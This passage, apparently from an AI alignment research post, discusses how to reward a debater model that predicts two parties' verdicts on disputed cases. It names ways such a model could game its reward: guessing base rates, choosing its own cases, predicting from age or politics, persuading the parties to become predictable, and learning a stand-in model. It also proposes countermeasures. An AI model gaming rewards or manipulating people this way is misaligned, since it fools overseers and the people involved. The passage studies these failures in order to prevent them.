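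The score depends heavily on the choice of cases. If the parties keep their original verdicts in eight cases out of ten, a debater that gives every verdict an 80% chance of staying the same will average 0.84 without understanding anything. So the reward should count only the improvement over that guess. The cases also have to cover any crux the debater missed, or the reward won't penalize giving up early. For the same reason, the debater can't be allowed to choose them.

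This is a good job for a challenger. It could be rewarded for proposing cases on which its own predictions turn out better than the first debater's. The parties' verdicts would decide who was right, so the challenger would gain nothing by quibbling or having the last word. The maths experiment offers some support for this. A critic rewarded for correctly judging whether solutions were right learned to do so, while one that had to convince the judge of the truth improved only slowly.

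A debater might predict people's verdicts from their age or politics without understanding the dispute well enough to explain it. To prevent this, the debater's reward could depend on how accurately someone who doesn't know the parties predicts their verdicts after reading the report. The debater could also make the parties more predictable by persuading them, so it would be safer to collect their verdicts before they talk to it. What people say about an imagined case may also not match what they would do in a real one.

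The biggest practical problem is that training could require thousands of verdicts, and people are slow to give them. A language model could play the two friends instead, but the debater would then learn to predict the model. Someone would have to keep checking the model's verdicts against those of real people, especially on cases where the debater had started to do well.
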